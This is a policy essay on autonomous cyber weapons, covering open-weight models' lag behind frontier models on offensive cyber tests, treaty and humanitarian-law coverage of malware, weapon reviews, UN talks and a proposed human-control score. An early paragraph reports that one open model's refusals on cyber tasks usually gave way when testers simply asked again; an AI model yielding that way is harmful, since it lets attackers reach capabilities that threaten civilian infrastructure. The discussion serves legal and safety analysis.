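An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download, run and change. Its developer cannot withdraw it, monitor how people use it or stop them from removing its safeguards. The lag between closed and open-weight models therefore shows how long providers can control a given level of ability.

AISI estimated this lag in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. On The Last Ones, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of just under seven months. For most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

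The open models were also cheaper. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. Safeguards were little obstacle, since DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task but usually complied when AISI asked again. Although it was the cheapest model, it was not the best value, because it did worse on The Last Ones than a closed model seven months older.

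AISI considers the estimate from its ranges weaker than the one from the short tasks, because it has only a few ranges. A model may also stall because it lacks a particular hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan, and the results don't show which. More importantly, GLM-5.2 matched models from before the large jump in April 2026, so the estimate doesn't show how soon open models will match Mythos Preview or its successors. A later test suggests that this could take longer. Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

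OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If the four-to-seven-month lag held, an open-weight model would match it between January and April 2027. AISI similarly expects that open-weight models may reach comparable cyber abilities in 2027, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. An attacker would still need servers powerful enough to run such a model, but no AI company could turn it off.

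## Which rules apply to autonomous cyber weapons

Only rules that governments accept can restrain attacks that no AI company can stop. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous cyber weapons. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) text on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) might cover some of them, and international humanitarian law (IHL) covers those that armies use in war. But it is uncertain how either applies to an attack that breaks no hardware.

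### Whether the CCW text covers software

A hypothetical program enters a power company's network, searches for the controllers that supply hospitals, and cuts the power to each hospital it finds, without anyone approving the individual hospitals. Patients on ventilators die where the back-up generators fail. Whether this program is a LAWS depends on a few words that diplomats chose mainly with drones, guns and missiles in mind.

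The word "conventional" comes from the title of the CCW. In arms control it usually means any weapon that isn't nuclear, chemical or biological, and in that sense malware is conventional. But it can also mean "physical", as when Vignard contrasts conventional weapons with cyber operations. The December 2025 text of the GGE on LAWS leaves open which meaning applies. It applies "within the scope of the application of the CCW", a phrase still in square brackets, and never mentions cyber operations.

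The word "lethal" rules out fewer cyber weapons than it seems to, because under the chair's reading a weapon only has to be capable of killing. Stuxnet showed that software can have physical effects, which could kill directly, although Vignard notes that some people may think cyberattacks are not lethal. The hospital program kills less directly, since it opens a circuit breaker and the patients die from what follows. The text does not specify how closely the weapon and the death must be connected. If any foreseeable death counts, most software that can interfere with power, water or medical equipment is potentially lethal.

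A LAWS must also combine at least one weapon with "technological components". In a drone, the warhead is the weapon, and the camera and computer are components. In the hospital program, the code that opens the breakers could be the weapon, and the code that searches the network could be a component. A government that wanted to exclude software from the definition could argue that code is not a weapon, so the program contains no weapon.

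Stuxnet identified and selected its targets, but it is less clear when it "engaged" one. It infected about 100,000 computers and, as far as anyone knows, sabotaged one plant. A limit on the number of engagements would have stopped it almost at once if infecting a computer counted as engaging it, but would have let it spread freely if only sabotage counted.

Even if governments agreed that software can be a LAWS, the best-known cyber weapons might not qualify. People chose the plant at Natanz as Stuxnet's target, so Stuxnet would probably fall under the exception for specific targets in paragraph 25. NotPetya damaged whatever it could reach, which is hard to describe as selecting targets. The wording fits the hospital program better, because its developers described a type of target and left the software to find targets of that type.

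Governments have said little about which rules apply to autonomous cyber weapons. In 2016 the CCW parties asked for more attention to the risks that cyber operations pose in relation to LAWS, and in 2017 the GGE's chair asked whether autonomous systems are best pictured as physical robots or virtual machines. In 2026 Belgium objected that the words "with lethal force" would exclude cyber weapons, which suggests that it thought the text might otherwise include them. The United States' 2012 directive on autonomous weapons excludes cyber systems. People familiar with the drafting told Vignard that this was a practical choice, since the special problems of cyber would have delayed an urgent document. The ICRC's working definition, a weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention, does not exclude cyber weapons.

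The wording could therefore cover malware, but governments have not agreed that it does. They could settle the question during the GGE's new two-year mandate, either by explicitly including software or by excluding it under the clause that allows them to exclude types of system. Including software would not by itself bind anyone. Türkiye, for example, joined the consensus on the understanding that the set of elements creates no new legal obligations, according to a UN transcript.

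### Why governments began with physical weapons

In 2016 Kenneth Anderson, a law professor at American University in Washington, found it odd that governments were discussing a treaty on weapons he considered hypothetical while showing little interest in one on cyber weapons. Cyber weapons could copy themselves, reach civilians in many countries at once, and come from a small team or even one person. He asked, in effect, why there was no campaign to ban them.

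He disputed that a cyber treaty would be harder to enforce than a treaty on physical autonomous weapons. Robots use the same sensors, software and motors as civilian machines, so governments could secretly develop physical weapons after signing a ban, as they could cyber weapons.

Anderson offered several hypotheses. The main one is self-interest. Many governments could already build cyber weapons and did not want to give them up, whereas only a handful could build advanced autonomous weapons. The others had reason to restrain that handful, whether to gain time to catch up, to hold back the United States, or to get something in return for dropping the idea. Another hypothesis is that Human Rights Watch had chosen autonomous weapons as its cause, and some European governments that felt safe under American protection followed without much reflection. He also argued that governments think more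 realistically about weapons that already exist. Officials who know their own cyber weapons can see how a treaty would constrain them and how hard it would be to enforce, but they are more easily drawn to sweeping principles when a weapon does not yet exist.

Anderson's starting point is out of date. The Russian drone at Zaporizhzhia was cheap and probably chose its own target, so autonomous weapons are neither hypothetical nor limited to a few rich countries. Still, 163 governments backed a call for negotiations in October 2026. If most governments mainly wanted to restrain a technological elite, their support should have faded as the technology became cheap. His argument from self-interest fits the opponents better, since Russia, Israel and the United States all resist binding rules and have advanced weapons industries.

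He was right that cyber weapons could do enormous damage far from any battlefield, as NotPetya did a year after his article. However, he expected cyber warfare to remain more destructive than autonomous weapons "by orders of magnitude", which depends on the kinds of harm counted. NotPetya's documented harm was mostly financial, and campaigners may find it easier to mobilise people against machines that kill than against software that erases disks.

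### When a cyber operation is an attack

IHL applies only in armed conflict, and its rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions mainly restrict "attacks". An army therefore has much more freedom if its cyber operation does not count as an attack. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), the usual reference, sets out how a group of legal experts think existing law applies in cyberspace. It came from a project started by NATO's cyber defence centre and is not binding on any government.

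Under the manual's Rule 92, a cyber operation is an attack if one can reasonably expect it to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. The experts disagreed over whether a loss of function without physical damage is enough, as Nayak and colleagues point out. The difference matters for several operations described earlier, if one assumes that each took place during an armed conflict:

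| Operation | If only injury or physical damage counts | If loss of function also counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stuxnet's sabotage of centrifuges | Attack | Attack |
| NotPetya's erasure of Maersk's disks | Probably not | Attack |
| The 2015 power cut in western Ukraine | Only if the attackers could expect people to be hurt | Probably, unless the outage was too short to count |
| The program that cuts hospitals' power | Attack, because deaths are foreseeable | Attack |
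| GTG-1002's theft of data | Not an attack | Not an attack |

The stricter test gives a strange result for Maersk, because burning 45,000 of its computers would clearly have been an attack, but erasing them so thoroughly that the company had to reinstall every one might not have been. Yet if any loss of function counted, blocking a ministry's website for ten minutes would also be an attack. A reasonable middle position would count a loss of function only if the owner needs substantial repairs to reverse it, which would include reinstalling software.

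This dispute would also arise if the CCW covered cyber weapons. The December text prohibits using LAWS whose "effects in attack" people cannot anticipate and limit, so a government could accept the ban and still claim that erasing civilian computers is not an attack. Hospitals have an extra safeguard because Article 12 of Additional Protocol I requires armies to respect and protect medical units at all times.

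Nayak and colleagues also think it is unclear whether an operation that AI initiates can be an attack when no person selected the target. That seems a smaller problem, since Rule 92 depends on the expected effects, not who or what picked the target. They are more convincing on state responsibility. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on the subject, whatever a state's organs do counts as the state's conduct. If a military cyber command releases a program that selects a hospital as a target by itself, the state is responsible, just as if an officer had selected it.

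Holding a state responsible for the actions of a group outside its armed forces is much harder. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice required a state to have "effective control" of the operation, and held that financing and equipping a group, and even selecting its targets, was not enough. Convicting an individual is also difficult, because the particular attack may be one that nobody intended or foresaw.

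### Legal reviews before use

Article 36 of the same protocol requires its parties to check whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The Tallinn Manual applies this duty to cyber weapons. The United States never joined the protocol, but a 2011 US Air Force instruction that Anderson cites provides for reviews of "weapons and cyber capabilities". According to Nayak and colleagues, no government has publicly reviewed an AI cyber weapon.

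Such a review would be difficult. Reviewers can read a worm's code and find its target check and end date, but they cannot read a neural network in the same way. Vignard wrote in 2017 that nobody could verify that a system based on a neural network would perform as requested, and that verification is harder if the system keeps learning after release. For AI agents, reviewers also have to decide what counts as the weapon. An attacker can connect the same hacking program to a different model in minutes, which may completely change its choice of targets. Under the December text, governments should review any change that significantly affects how a LAWS identifies and selects targets. For agents, that should mean a new review for every new model.

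Anderson preferred reviews to a treaty because reviews examine a particular weapon in a particular setting. He expected common standards to emerge from these reviews over time, but only if the leading military powers shared enough information. Those powers have a strong reason not to, because a cyber weapon that relies on an unknown flaw is worthless once the flaw becomes public.

Nayak and colleagues propose making reviews more independent. Each panel would include an outside expert on AI governance and a specialist in IHL, and the government would deposit the findings with the ICRC within 90 days of the weapon being ready. A government could probably share findings without revealing the software flaw the weapon exploits, by describing only the target check, the limits on spread and the test results. Outsiders would then know what the weapon was supposed to do, but not whether the description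 was true.

### The UN talks on cyberspace

Governments discuss cyber operations in a separate UN process that Russia started with a resolution in 1998. Vignard's study found almost no overlap between this process and the CCW talks. Different diplomats attended, usually from different sections of their foreign ministries. The CCW meetings were open to campaigners and technical experts, while the cyber groups had 15 to 25 member states and admitted no observers, not even other governments. Neither meaningful human control nor Article 36 reviews came up in the cyber groups.

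She nevertheless advised against merging the two, because cyber operations raise questions about basic terms in the UN Charter, such as "territory" and "armed attack", that physical weapons do not. She advised each side to follow the other's work, since whatever governments agree about human control over drones could influence the law on software. Her advice is reasonable as far as the Charter is concerned, but it leaves nobody clearly responsible for deciding how much human control an autonomous cyber weapon needs.

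The cyber process has since opened to all UN members. In July 2025 its working group adopted a final report, which confirms that international law applies in cyberspace. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* describes the report as watered down. China, Iran and others wanted it to call for "exclusively peaceful" uses of information technology, while the United States, Brazil and others thought this ignored the cyber operations already used in wars. The compromise dropped "exclusively" and added a reference to uses consistent with international law.

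The working group's report gives little space to AI. The negotiators shortened the paragraph on AI and quantum computing, though it still mentions large language models. According to IISD, a Canadian research institute, the report notes a need to ensure the safety and security of AI systems. This need is more about protecting AI than controlling what an AI weapon attacks. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* notes that the working group had no mandate to deal with AI.

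A permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, took over in 2026. Governments held an organisational session in March, and a later meeting ended without agreement on the agenda or on who should lead the thematic groups, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments*. Governments adopted the agenda on 20 July, the first day of a five-day plenary in New York. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* lists the forum's topics as threats, voluntary norms, international law, measures to build confidence between states, and help for countries with less capacity.

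That list has no separate heading for autonomy. Delegations had mentioned AI as an emerging challenge at the organisational session, according to Digital Watch's *2nd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. At the July plenary, the campaign group Access Now raised the cyber risks of AI, according to CADE's *Access Now urges UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. It is unclear whether any government discussed cyber weapons that choose their own targets. The thematic group on emerging threats and technological developments would be the most suitable place to discuss them. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, scheduled the thematic groups to meet from 7 to 11 December.

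Fewer outside experts will be there to raise the subject. Hakmeh and Kaspar (2026), in *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules*, report that governments blocked 50 of the 92 organisations that applied to take part, and that Russia alone objected to 43. A single government can block an applicant without giving a reason. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports that European countries rejected some Russian applicants, and that Russia justified its objections by accusing some groups of political bias.

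A government's view of binding law also depends heavily on the subject. According to Kommersant, Russia wanted new cyber rules to be legally binding at the July plenary, while most Western governments, led by the United States, wanted them to be voluntary. Four months later at the CCW, Russia refused even the word "negotiate". This contrast supports Anderson's emphasis on self-interest. Russia's stated concerns in the cyber talks were threats to sovereignty, interference in internal affairs, and the role of large technology companies as military contractors, so the binding rules it has in mind may have little to do with human control.

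### A score for human control

Nayak and colleagues propose to measure human control over a cyber weapon with a number between 0 and 1. Assessors rate five things on that scale: how well the state understands the weapon, how well it can predict the targets, whether it can stop the weapon, how much time it has before an action becomes irreversible, and whether others can audit what happened. The score is a weighted average:

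score = 0.25 × understanding + 0.25 × prediction + 0.30 × override + 0.10 × time + 0.10 × audit

The weights are illustrative, and no panel of experts has tested them. Override has the largest weight because the EU's AI Act and the ICRC both stress the ability to stop a system.

An average lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. For example, a worm's owners may have studied it well and aimed it carefully, but have no off switch and no time to intervene, while outside auditors have complete logs. Ratings of 0.8, 0.8, 0, 0 and 1 give the worm 0.2 + 0.2 + 0 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.5, half the maximum score for human control, even though nobody can stop it.

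Whether 0.5 is enough depends on a threshold:

threshold = 0.7*π* + 0.28

Here *π* is the probability that the most civilian-looking of the weapon's possible targets is in fact civilian. The 0.28 comes from the weight for override and an assumed minimum ratio of 15 between military advantage and civilian harm, which no court has adopted. At *π* = 0.85 the threshold is 0.875, and the worm fails. Below about 0.31, it passes. The table shows the case of *π* = 0.3, with the minimum that the paper's reference system would need for each item:

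| | Weight | Worm's rating | Reference minimum | Meets it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Prediction | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Override | 0.30 | 0 | 0.93 | No |
| Time | 0.10 | 0 | 0.3 | No |
| Audit | 0.10 | 1 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.49 | Yes |

The paper partly guards against this. A footnote gives a similar example, in which a weapon passes on its total score despite an override rating of only 0.6, and concludes that assessors must also check each item separately. The worm would fail that check. But the paper's proposed treaty clause omits this check. The clause lets a state escape responsibility if the weapon's total score exceeded the threshold and the harm came from an action outside its programmed limits. A state could therefore release a worm it cannot stop, claim that its targets are mostly military, and use the worm's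 unexpected behaviour as a defence. Adding the five minimum ratings to the clause would close this gap.

Another problem is that the state itself would probably estimate *π*. Cutting the estimate from 0.85 to 0.3 lowers the threshold from 0.875 to 0.49 without any change to the weapon. States that know the least about where their worm will go would also have the least reliable estimates. High values of *π* also make little legal sense, because an army that thinks a target is 85% likely to be civilian is not allowed to attack it, however good the weapon's off switch is.

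The paper applies the score to eleven past operations, and none comes near the threshold at *π* = 0.85. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign that kept access to American infrastructure for years, scores highest at 0.66. Stuxnet scores 0.44 and NotPetya 0.23. The ratings are not always consistent with the paper's scale. NotPetya gets 0.29 for override, although the paper says it had no built-in way to abort, which should mean zero. Correcting this would lower its total to about 0.14 without changing the verdict.

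Only an invented defensive system passes, with a score of 0.91. When the researchers had three instances of a language model rate the same cases independently, all three gave that system 0.80 to 0.82, below the threshold. The researchers accept that this leaves open whether any usable weapon could pass. They also concede that automatic defences are often designed without an override, because their value lies in acting faster than people can. The five questions are a useful checklist for a legal review, but the total score hides the most important answer.

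### Checking compliance

A rule is more credible if governments can check that others follow it. Arms control has often relied on counting weapons. Inspectors with access to a base can count launchers and drones, and watch a crew destroy them. Counting does not work for autonomous weapons, because inspectors cannot tell from the outside whether a weapon has software that chooses targets, and an army can install that software after the inspectors leave.

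Cyber weapons cannot be counted reliably. Vignard asks what proliferation means when anyone can copy a program countless times at almost no cost. A government could delete a worm in front of inspectors and keep a copy on a memory card. Vignard also considers it nearly impossible to tell whether a piece of code is military, and doubts that governments or companies would let inspectors read their code. Export controls have done little better. When the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates such controls, tried to limit the spread of intrusion software, they hampered legitimate research into security flaws.

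| What inspectors want to know | Autonomous drone | Worm | AI agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How many a state has | Countable, with access | No meaningful number | Limited by servers, which also have civilian uses |
| Whether it selects its own targets | Only from the software | Only from the code | Only from the model, its instructions and tests |
| Whether the state has destroyed it | Visible, for the hardware | Not provable | Not provable |
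| What it did in an attack | Wreckage, if the memory survives and is readable | Copies on the victims' machines | Traces of its commands, but usually not the model |

The last row is more favourable to verification than the others. A worm leaves copies of itself with its victims, so it can be easier to investigate than a drone, whose memory may burn or be encrypted. Researchers learned Stuxnet's target and end dates from such copies. Investigators lose this advantage with an agent, because its model usually stays on the attacker's server. They then have to work from the commands it sent or get records from whoever ran the model.

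Rules about how states use a weapon are therefore easier to check than rules about what they own. A government could help by depositing a digital fingerprint of every version of a weapon's software it has reviewed, a short code that is computed from the software and changes if anyone alters it, but does not reveal its contents. If investigators later recovered the program from a drone or a victim's computer, they could tell whether it was a reviewed version. Vignard suggests that shared ledgers such as blockchain might help with verification, and such a ledger could protect the deposited fingerprints from tampering. But neither the fingerprints nor the ledger would reveal a weapon that the government had never declared.
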